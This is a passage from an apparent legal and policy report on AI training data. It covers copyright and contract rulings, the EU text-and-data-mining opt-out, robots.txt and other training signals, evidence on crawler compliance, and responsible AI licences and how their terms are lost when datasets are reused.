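The settlement makes piracy expensive without making licences much more attractive. If Alsup is right, a developer can buy a second-hand book for perhaps $20 and scan it, instead of paying HarperCollins $5,000 for three years, and the bookseller can't make the sale depend on a safety test.

### The ruling against ROSS

The California rulings came from trial courts, and other judges don't have to follow them. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against the developer ROSS, a start-up that was building a search tool to rival Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Thomson Reuters had refused to license Westlaw's content to ROSS. ROSS then paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and graded answers. The contractor based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the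 points of law in a judgment.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose. The ruling helps data holders whose products compete with the model. A publisher of medical reference books, for example, would have a stronger case against a developer building a medical reference tool than against one building a general chatbot.

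The judgment does not settle how its reasoning applies to generative AI, because ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately in pending cases. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the rightsholders' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was too ready to let copyright cover headnotes, since there are few ways to state a point of law briefly.

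According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the Third Circuit found in April 2026 that a website's word-for-word republication of copyrighted building standards was probably fair use, because lawmakers had incorporated the standards into building codes. Fair use is still in dispute in the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in October, the judge called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

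### When copyright law displaces a website's terms

A website owner who can't rely on copyright may sue over the site's terms of use instead. The owner first has to show that the developer agreed to them. A crawler doesn't click a box to accept terms, and American courts generally enforce terms behind a link only if the visitor knew or should have known about them. The owner also has to show that the terms prohibit what the developer did. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not prohibit a data company from scraping public pages while logged out.

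Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because contract law is state law and the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts ask whether the claim involves something substantially different from unauthorised copying, and they disagree about how easily a contract claim passes this test. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence on ProCD's telephone listings, reasoning that a contract binds only those who agree to it.

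The Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics under licence but does not own their copyright. Its terms banned commercial copying, and it accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius had marked the transcriptions with a hidden pattern of straight and curly apostrophes, and the same pattern turned up on Google. The court nevertheless threw out the contract claim because it was essentially a complaint about copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

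*X v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed X's claims against a company that scraped and sold public posts. Users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence. He reasoned that if X could use its terms to decide who may copy those posts, it would be running a private copyright system that conflicts with the federal one. He treated claims about access to X's servers separately, but found that X had not adequately alleged any damage to the servers.

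Reddit is testing the same question in a lawsuit it filed against the AI developer Anthropic in a California state court in 2025. It alleges that Anthropic scraped its users' posts to train Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to Reddit's servers, interference with its contracts and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that several claims were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025)).

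In March 2026 a federal judge sent Reddit's scraping suit against Anthropic back to state court. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her reasons, which include Reddit's limits on the method and purpose of access, the burden on its servers and its privacy promises to users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited an alleged 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots. She was deciding only which court should hear the case and did not rule on whether Anthropic had broken the agreement.

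Reddit and Anthropic argued again in state court on 12 August, for nearly two hours, about whether copyright law displaces Reddit's claims, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December. Reddit also has a case in New York against SerpApi, which it accuses of scraping its content to sell to the AI search company Perplexity. In July a federal judge largely refused to dismiss that case (Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

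Copyright law should be less likely to displace a safety duty than a ban on copying. Copyright gives an owner no right to have a model tested, so a claim over a skipped test is different from a copyright claim. The website would still have to prove that the developer agreed to the duty, and show what the website lost because the developer skipped the test. If the website instead sought compensation for the copying, because it allowed copying only by developers that test their models, a court could well treat the claim like Genius's.

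### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two text-and-data-mining exceptions, which allow automated analysis of works that the user can lawfully access. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research. Owners can't opt out of it, and any contract term that contradicts it is unenforceable. Article 4 is open to everyone, including AI companies, but owners can reserve their rights, using machine-readable means for online content. A company then needs a licence to copy the reserved works for training, and the owner can put safety terms in that licence.

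The first generative AI case to reach the CJEU concerns these exceptions. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of the publisher's news articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion that Article 4 generally covers training. He also thinks the court should decline to answer the training questions in this case, because there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judges have yet to rule, and his opinion does not bind them.

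Szpunar treats live retrieval less favourably. A chatbot is free to use the facts in an article, but it may infringe the press publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall to fetch the article, or if its answer follows the wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original.

The opinion would also give owners fairly wide freedom in how they opt out. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and would also accept a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court had rejected a photographer's plain-language reservation from 2021, partly because it doubted that machines could interpret such wording at that time. A company that sells a model capable of analysing contracts will find it harder to argue that its crawler can't understand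 terms of use.

Allowing copying only after a developer files a testing plan might therefore work on a public page too. If an owner reserved its rights against developers that hadn't filed a plan, they would have no exception to rely on, and their copying could infringe copyright even without a contract. Nobody seems to have tested this in court. This approach would also do nothing about a developer that filed a plan, copied the pages and then dropped the tests, unless the developer had separately promised to run them.

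Memorisation may also fall outside the exception. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, which the exception did not cover. A copyright owner whose work a model has memorised might have a claim over the model itself, whereas a website owner whose pages cannot be recovered from the model would have to rely on the opt-out.

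Some public rules support the opt-out. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting the opt-out and to publish a summary of their training data. The summary may reveal broad sources, but it is unlikely to show whether a particular page was included. A consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), suggests excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping as one way to limit the collection of personal data.

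In a Belgian case about online services, also from November 2026, Szpunar accepted that a state may supervise negotiations with press publishers and make services disclose the information needed to set a price. The CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) adds that both sides must remain free not to sign. On that view, a supervised negotiation could not force a developer to accept safety tests. Szpunar does not expect copyright to impose such obligations, and wrote in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026) that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

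The United Kingdom's text-and-data-mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission. It can avoid this requirement by training abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. In late 2024, the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, like the EU's, but backed away after creative industries strongly opposed it.

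### What a website can post

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists crawlers by name and which parts of the site each may visit. Until now, an owner who wanted to opt out of AI training had to know every developer's crawler and write a separate rule for each.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a shared training signal in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the signal, and Anthropic is also implementing it. Site owners write ordinary allow and disallow rules under one common label, for instance to exclude a whole site except its press kit. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls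 the effort voluntary.

*Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley) adds no new commands to robots.txt, so a site owner can only allow or refuse training. Adding a line such as "safety test required" wouldn't help, because Google's software discards lines it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

A group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in 2025. A line in a website's robots.txt points to a licence file, where the owner can permit or prohibit particular uses and ask for payment, such as a fee per crawl. The file can also link to custom terms. RSL's standard vocabulary covers uses and payment rather than model testing. An owner could put a safety duty in the linked terms, but a crawler that ignores the robots.txt line won't find them.

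Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open content licences, proposed its own signals in June 2025. Owners can use them to ask developers to give something back, such as credit, support for the owner or a contribution to shared resources. One option is to ask that the AI system be open, which could encourage a developer to publish its weights.

| Signal | What an owner can express | Can it carry a safety duty? |
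|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit which pages | No |
| Shared training signal | Whether developers may train on which pages | No |
| RSL | Permitted uses, payment and a link to other terms | Only in the linked terms |
| Creative Commons signals | Credit, contributions or openness in return for use | Not among the proposed signals |
| Terms of use | Anything the owner can put into words | Yes, but they may not bind the developer |

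These signals also depend on the website owner's software. TheDropTimes' *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (2026) explains that Drupal, a program for running websites, can store a licence for each item, but publishing a training preference is a separate task. A photograph's restrictive licence might therefore be stored in the site's database but never reach a crawler.

### Whether crawlers obey

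*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few controlled experiments on whether bots follow robots.txt. Researchers at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and studied the logs of 130 bots over 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The experiment is a decent test of behaviour, but it covered only one institution's websites.

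TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 3.3% of their requests to its customers' sites in the last quarter of 2024 and in about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit sells a remedy for the problem, and its customers may attract more scraping than other sites. But the true rate could be higher, because the figures don't include bots that pass as human readers.

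In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, created new websites that no search engine had listed and banned all bots in their robots.txt files. Perplexity could still answer detailed questions about the sites. Cloudflare concluded that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, the company used an undeclared one that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser and made three to six million requests a day across Cloudflare's network. Perplexity disputed this. ChatGPT obeyed the ban in the same test, so the problem varies by company.

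Much of this traffic fetches pages to answer a user's question, and some companies argue that such visits aren't crawling. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about training than they seem. They also predate the shared training signal, which had not taken effect anywhere by early November 2026. Nobody can tell from a crawler's visit what happens to the page afterwards. A developer could respect the signal on the site itself and still train on a copy that someone else collected.

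### What blocking adds

A website can also refuse to send the page. The simplest filters check the crawler's name, which its operator can fake. Better filters check its network address or behaviour, or require a cryptographic signature. A login or paywall is stricter, but it also turns away some readers. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers and offered some sites a way to charge crawlers per visit.

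Blocking can also make terms binding. If crawlers need a key to enter, the website can issue keys only to developers that accept its contract, including a safety duty, and cancel a developer's key after a breach. The owner then has proof that the developer agreed to the terms, which a link at the bottom of a page does not provide. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) notes that the federal judge in Reddit's case relied largely on Reddit's user agreements and technical safeguards.

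The law often treats a barrier differently from a request. US law separately prohibits circumventing technology that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025), a New York federal judge ruled that robots.txt is not such a technology, comparing it to a "keep off the grass" sign. A paywall is much more likely to qualify. In the EU, under Szpunar's opinion, a developer that circumvents a paywall could not rely on the mining exception, because its access would be unlawful.

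### How much bargaining power is left

Szpunar thinks the power to block scraping and the right to sue over recognisable answers leave press publishers in a strong position against chatbot companies. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disagrees. Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search engine that brings it most of its readers. A chatbot that loses one publisher can also get the news from another. This objection is convincing for Google's live retrieval but matters less for training, since the new opt-out does not affect search rankings and other developers' crawlers are easier to block separately.

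For training on public pages, the most that a developer will give up for a licence is roughly the legal cost it expects to avoid. Let q be the chance that a court makes it pay for unlicensed training, and D the amount. With F for the fee and C for the cost of the safety terms, as before, a developer that looks only at the money signs if

q × D > F + C.

Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance of having to pay 20 million. It will give up at most 2 million for a licence. If the publisher charges a 1.5 million fee, only 0.5 million remains for testing. A ruling that training is fair use would bring the chance of having to pay, q, close to zero. The publisher could then attach safety terms only to things that the public page doesn't provide, such as a reliable feed or well-organised archives.

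A hospital or a laboratory has a stronger bargaining position than a public website, because a favourable fair use ruling doesn't give a developer a copy of records it has never seen. The developer in the earlier example would give up as much as 5 million for such data, because its next best source was that much worse. A website can move towards this position by putting new material behind a login, but developers probably already have copies of its older pages, which a login won't recover.

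## Responsible AI licences

Developers use responsible AI licences (RAILs) to publish a model or dataset for anyone to use while trying to prevent uses such as harassment or surveillance. In *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that promotes these licences, sets two requirements for calling a licence a RAIL. The licence must ban certain uses, and it must require anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same bans on the next user.

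Under the second requirement, a hospital's ban on use for insurance pricing could bind an insurer that downloads a model trained on the hospital's scans. But this works only if the data licence applies to the trained model, and most RAILs don't cover data.

### Where the idea came from

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposal for responsible AI licences to 2018. The RAIL Initiative followed in 2019, and Contractor and colleagues made the legal case in a paper first circulated in 2020. At the time, a team worried about misuse had to choose between releasing its work with no control over its use and holding some of it back. OpenAI had initially published only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to generate deceptive or abusive text.

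Contractor and colleagues showed how a licence could ban uses based on a model's known weaknesses. One of their sample clauses forbids using a weather model outside the northeastern United States, because it was trained only on data from that region and made very poor forecasts elsewhere. Another forbids using an image-captioning model to describe scenes to visually impaired people, since a wrong description could endanger them. The licences that developers later adopted mostly contain general lists of harmful uses instead.

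### How the licence works

BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote a RAIL in 2022 for its language model BLOOM, then adapted it for other models. The adapted version (BigScience, 2022) lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the model for free under a perpetual and "irrevocable" copyright licence. In return, users agree not to use the model for any of 13 listed purposes. Some of these, such as exploiting minors, are illegal almost everywhere, and one item bans breaking the law. Other items ban uses that are legal in many countries, such as giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

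Anyone who distributes the model must include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. The duty also covers derivatives, including fine-tuned versions and models trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. A company could therefore build a chatbot on the model and sell it under a commercial licence, but that licence would have to contain the bans.

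The termination terms are weak. A user who sues over patents in the model automatically loses the patent licence, but no clause ends the licence of a user who breaks one of the bans. BigScience reserves only a right to restrict the banned use, "remotely or otherwise", which is of little help once someone has a copy on their own computer. *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, from the code-model research project BigCode, acknowledges that the project's models have no built-in mechanism for such restrictions. A provider can cut off only people who use the model through its online service.

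BigScience could still argue that a banned use falls outside the permission, because the grant is subject to the licence's other terms. BigCode later strengthened this argument for its own models by leaving out the word "irrevocable" and making compliance with the bans "a condition to the grants". As with any licence condition, though, the breach would have to involve an act that copyright controls, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

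### Versions for data, models and code

The RAIL Initiative adds letters to a licence's name to show what the bans apply to: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. "Open" at the front means the work is free and users may relicense it if they keep the bans. BigScience's adapted licence is thus an OpenRAIL-M. A research RAIL allows research but not commercial use.

A licence that bans certain uses of one part of an AI system doesn't automatically cover the other parts. BLOOM's bans apply to the model, but its source code had already been released under ordinary open-source terms. BigScience and BigCode state that their model licences do not license the training data.

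A hospital or archive would need a RAIL-D, a type of licence that has been named but barely developed. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* lists ready-to-use licences for applications, models and source code, but none for data. When the group launched an online licence generator in March 2024, *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* promised a data option "soon". *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that still offered licences only for models, source code and applications.

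### From a dataset to a model

One large dataset, Dolma, did carry bans of this kind. It contains 3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopaedias. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), an American non-profit, released it in August 2023 under its own ImpACT licence, whose terms depend on how risky the institute considers the work. AI2 (2023) rated Dolma as medium risk.

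A developer that wanted to train a model on Dolma and publish it first had to provide its details and tick a box to accept the licence, according to AI2's *Dolma* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The developer could then use the data internally and create derivatives, but could not pass on the dataset itself.

Before releasing a derivative, the developer had to put AI2's bans into an enforceable agreement with its own users. The bans cover military weapons and surveillance, among other uses. The developer also had to complete a Derivative Impact Report, a short form about the derivative and its intended use. AI2 says the report relies on people's honesty.

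All of this applied to the trained model only if the model was a derivative of the data. AI2's plain-language summary lists "a model trained on some or all of our data" as an example of a derivative. But AI2 tells readers to rely on the legal text instead of the summary, and its *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), from the same family of licences, has a narrower definition that covers modifications of the data and derivative works "considered copyrighted works under U.S. copyright laws".

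If the same definition governed Dolma, an edited copy of the dataset would clearly qualify as a derivative, but a model's weights would qualify only if a court accepted that the model was a derivative work of its training data. Developers would certainly dispute that, especially for a model that hadn't memorised any of the text. A data holder that wants its bans to apply to models trained on its data should therefore name trained models in the definition, much as NIH designated generative models as derivatives of its genomic data.

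AI2's own rights in the data were also uncertain, since it had not written the web pages and articles in Dolma. The Hugging Face user hac541309 asked in *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc* whether AI2 could redistribute Wikipedia's text under ImpACT, given that Wikipedia's own licence sets conditions on reuse. AI2 would probably have had to rely mainly on the contract users accepted by ticking the box. That contract wouldn't bind someone who collected the same pages independently.

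The low-risk ImpACT licence has a termination clause, which BigScience's lacks. AI2 can end the licence if a user doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days of being told about it. The user must then delete the data and stop using any derivatives that violate the bans. If the breach was a banned use, AI2 may also announce that the user broke the rules. An announcement could worry a company that cares about its reputation, and it costs AI2 much less than a lawsuit.

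AI2 removed the use bans from Dolma's licence in April 2024, eight months after releasing the dataset. It explained in *Making a switch* (2024) that researchers were using Dolma in unexpected ways, such as predicting what closed models had trained on, and needed a more flexible licence. The new licence requires attribution but does not ban any uses. AI2 also applied it to people who had already downloaded the data, and let them choose a different licence for their derivatives.

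McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the change enabled AI2 to release its own OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that doesn't ban any uses. AI2 had little need of the change for this because it set Dolma's terms itself, but an outside developer would have faced a conflict between Dolma's earlier licence and Apache 2.0. AI2 said it made the change to make research easier. It did not say whether the earlier licence's bans had prevented any harm.

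### How many developers use these licences

The commonly cited figure of about 40,000 repositories with responsible AI licences (RAILs) by the end of 2023 comes from McDuff and colleagues, who used Hugging Face's records to count the licence labels on models. In January 2024 they found 174,163 model repositories with a licence, of which 41,700 had a RAIL, up from 209 in September 2022. Another 3,566 used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which contains similar bans.

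In 2025 McDuff and colleagues repeated the exercise on about 1.7 million models, most of which had no licence.

| | January 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with any licence | 174,163 | Almost 650,000 |
| Share of those with a RAIL | 24.0% | 12.1% |
| Models with a RAIL | 41,700 | About 79,000, calculated from the share |

The 2025 paper presents this as increasing adoption, but while the number of models rose, the share of licensed models roughly halved. The comparison is imperfect because the later paper uses "RAIL" for any licence with use bans, whereas the earlier one counted Llama 2 separately. But the broader definition should have raised the share, so it doesn't explain the fall.

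Neither figure shows how many developers deliberately chose a RAIL. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released under a RAIL, has to keep the bans, and text-to-image models were the most common type under these licences in the 2024 study. Thousands of repositories may therefore reflect one original decision. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by downloads instead, RAILs fell from second place to fourth. Both counts cover only models, so they do not show how many datasets have such a licence.

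The 2024 study also included half-hour interviews with four experienced AI researchers and developers who had released work under a RAIL. They wanted to share their models but worried about misuse, and felt that existing open-source licences did not fit. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another that users struggle to tell one licence from the next. Because all four had already chosen a RAIL, their accounts help explain why developers adopt one, but not why most choose something else.

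The licence generator gives a better idea of what people want to ban. Between March 2024 and May 2025, users created 308 licences with it, not counting obvious tests. Every licence included ten mandatory bans, and users could add up to 15 more. More than half of the licences covered models, and nearly half covered source code. The research-only version was the most popular.

Users were least likely to select bans on activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. That seems a poor reason to leave these bans out now that models can help with biology and hacking. The study counts the licences people generated and gives examples of projects that used them, but it doesn't count those projects.

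Some model developers have changed their minds about bans. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open-source licence and back again. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached bans to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes a compromise. The weights are under an Apache 2.0 licence, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first agree to a separate acceptable-use policy. Since Apache 2.0 lets anyone redistribute the weights, someone who gets them elsewhere may never have agreed to the policy.

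### Who would enforce a ban

The RAIL Initiative advises a licensor to contact the violator first, in case the breach was a mistake. If that fails, the licensor can ask the site hosting the model to remove it, or go to court as a last resort. The group illustrates this advice with three imagined cases and cites no actual takedown, termination or lawsuit. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not tested these clauses.

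A request to the hosting site could work well when someone republishes a model without the bans, because anyone can read the new licence. It would help much less when someone runs the model privately to write fake reviews. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking whether people obey the bans "severely lacking". Software can scan a product for licensed code but may not reveal what people do with that code. Hidden marks in a model's output could eventually help trace misuse, though someone would still have to find and report the output.

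Even when someone discovers a breach, it may be unclear who can act on it. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him. He can't tell from BigScience's licence whether he could sue the stranger, whether BigScience could, or whether the company would have to. The licence obliges the company to make the bans enforceable, but does not clearly oblige it to enforce them.

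Mitchell suggests that licences could require developers to act against users who break the bans and to report suspected violations to the original licensor. Licences could also give the people harmed a right to sue. The right to sue would help most, because a victim of harassment has a much stronger reason to pursue the case than a research group that gave its model away. But it might also deter companies from adopting the model.

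The bans in a responsible AI licence (RAIL) may deter some users without a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues point out that large organisations have lawyers review the licences of the software they use, and so tend to obey the terms to avoid litigation. Mitchell also thinks a credible legal threat works on people who can be found and held to account. A RAIL is therefore more likely to stop a bank from automating loan refusals than to stop an anonymous scammer. Because the model is free to download, the licensor usually has no payments or future deliveries to withhold from either.

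### Objections to private bans

Vague bans are hard to obey and enforce. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence for JSON, a common data format, which requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil". They concede that most users can convince themselves they aren't evil. The newer lists of banned uses are more specific but still depend heavily on words like "harm". A clear ban can also be too broad. BigScience's licence bans all medical advice, which would rule out a chatbot that tells people to see a doctor about chest pain. BigCode narrowed this ban to advice intended to replace a professional's.

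Standard wording would help, and there is some agreement to build on. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences in 2024 and reduced them to 22 kinds of ban. Most of the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. But the RAIL for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, left out two of BigScience's bans that were arguably the most relevant to it. These prohibited impersonating people without consent and publishing machine-made content without saying so.

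A more basic objection is that private developers should not decide what everyone else may do. BigCode replies that people who create a model should do all they can to prevent it from causing harm. The RAIL Initiative adds that a user who has fixed the problem behind a ban can ask the licensor for separate permission. This is reasonable if the licensor answers, but a small clinic that wanted to use a banned medical feature, even with its own regulator's approval, would depend on the judgement of a research group that might have disbanded.

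The bans also conflict with the accepted definition of open source, which forbids licences from restricting the fields in which software can be used. The RAIL Initiative agrees that its licences don't qualify as open source. A developer who builds on a RAIL model therefore can't release the result under a normal open-source licence. McDuff and colleagues warn that a project containing software under the GPL, a widely used free software licence, may be unable to adopt an OpenRAIL.

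In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAILs unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the Foundation's argument that bans on harmful uses stop people from using programs for the common good. The Foundation also objects that the licences don't require developers to release the training data and code that users need to control their own computing. It would rather see more software under copyleft licences like its own GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share the source code.

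The Foundation is right that a list of bans does not make a model transparent. Outsiders could examine a model more thoroughly if they had its training data and code than if they had only a promise from its users. But copyleft would not stop anyone from using the model for surveillance. Like the bans, copyleft restricts later users through a licence, so the disagreement is partly about which restrictions are worth having. One advantage of a duty to share source code is that customers can often notice when a company ignores it.

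### Bans that come close to safety duties

Almost all the clauses that McDuff and colleagues compared only prohibit particular uses, so a developer can release an untested model as long as it repeats the bans. A few require more, such as the clause in Llama 2's terms that forbids users to hide known dangers of their AI system from the people who use it. Like NIH's duty to report harmful research, this clause covers only known dangers.

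AI2's low-risk licence goes further for fully automated decisions, banning them unless the user has done the necessary checks and put technical and administrative safeguards in place, in line with "industry best practices", to prevent harmful outputs and malicious uses. Since the licence covers datasets as well as models, this requirement is close to a safety duty in a data licence. However, the licence doesn't specify any test or who should review the results, and the requirement applies only to decisions made without a human involved.

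Contractor and colleagues also drafted a sample clause that imposes a continuing duty. It forbids using the technology to spread propaganda, and requires users who discover that they are doing so unintentionally to take countermeasures, including human review. A data holder could adapt the clause to dangerous capabilities by requiring the developer to test for them before release and fix whatever it finds. But when anyone can accept a public licence with a click, usually nobody is assigned to read the test results.

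### When a community writes the terms

AI researchers who write a list of bans may overlook what matters to the people whose data they use. Contractor and colleagues suggest letting data contributors vote on a system's licence. This would be difficult for existing collections. Wikipedia's editors, for example, contribute under a fixed licence and can't individually add bans to it. People who generate data by using a search engine may not even know that they are contributing.

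SIL International, a non-profit that works on minority languages, wrote a RAIL for models of indigenous languages to protect speakers of those languages from harmful uses. According to the RAIL Initiative, SIL governs the licence. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, instead wrote its own Kaitiakitanga licence for its language data. Kaitiakitanga is the Māori principle of guardianship, and the broadcaster regards itself as the data's guardian rather than its owner. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which came out of work on African language data, requires more of users in rich countries than of users in developing ones.

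An OpenRAIL gives everyone the same permission and restricts how they use the licensed material. Community licences like these also cover who benefits from the data, so they may require a developer to give something back. A community that considers each request separately can ask what the developer plans to build and refuse if the answer is worrying. By contrast, anyone who accepts the licence and fills in a form automatically gets access to one of AI2's other datasets on Hugging Face.

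## What happens to licence terms when datasets are reused

A responsible AI licence requires anyone who passes on a model to pass on the licence's bans too, but the licence labels on public websites suggest that few application developers do. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application using that model. Where every stage had a recognised licence, each type of restrictive licence reached the application less than 7% of the time.

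### How ImageNet's ban on commercial use disappears

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that developers use to train image recognition models. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), quote its terms, which allow researchers to use it "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes". The ban disappears in three steps:

1. On Hugging Face, the popular version called ImageNet-1K has no definite licence label. Jewitt and colleagues class it as "Unknown", a category that includes vague labels such as "other". A visitor who checks only the label won't learn of the ban.
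2. Meta trained its image model ConvNeXt on ImageNet-1K and published it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.
3. A company that wants to put ConvNeXt in a product checks the model's label and finds nothing about ImageNet's terms.

Jewitt and colleagues found 243 models listed as trained on ImageNet-1K and 1,709 applications downstream of them. Of the models, 208 had a definite licence.

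ImageNet's terms don't mention trained models, so it is much less clear that anyone broke them. Peng and colleagues found online discussions in which developers asked about this. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, passed on legal advice that a model's weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use". One commenter wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did".

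Peng and colleagues argue that a company would fairly clearly violate ImageNet's terms by training a commercial model on it, but can get much the same benefit by downloading a model that someone else has already trained on it. To close this loophole, they advise dataset creators to specify what people may do with models trained on their data.

### Missing and wrong labels

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has traced the licences of thousands of datasets by hand. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023), covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections, which experts chose because developers commonly use them to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, annotators searched the original paper and the dataset's pages on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (an index of research papers and their code) for a licence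 that the creators had given to the data itself. If they found several, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

The three websites showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the search, about 31% still had none. The researchers also report that the sites label 16% to 29% of datasets too permissively, often because someone mistook the licence on the accompanying code for a licence on the data. But that range includes restricted datasets with no label. The annotators found 432 datasets whose terms limited them to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face showed such a limit for only 93 of them, no licence for 217, and a licence that permits commercial use for the other 122.

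Some of those 432 datasets contain text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI prohibits its customers from using such text to develop competing models, and the audit counts this as a non-commercial restriction. The restriction may not bind someone who got the text from a third party.

A licence label can also be wrong because the uploader had no right to license the material. The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A Danish rightsholders' group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

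*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit for the Initiative, examines the terms of the websites and AI models that the data originally came from. In the table, "content" means tokens of text or hours of recordings.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
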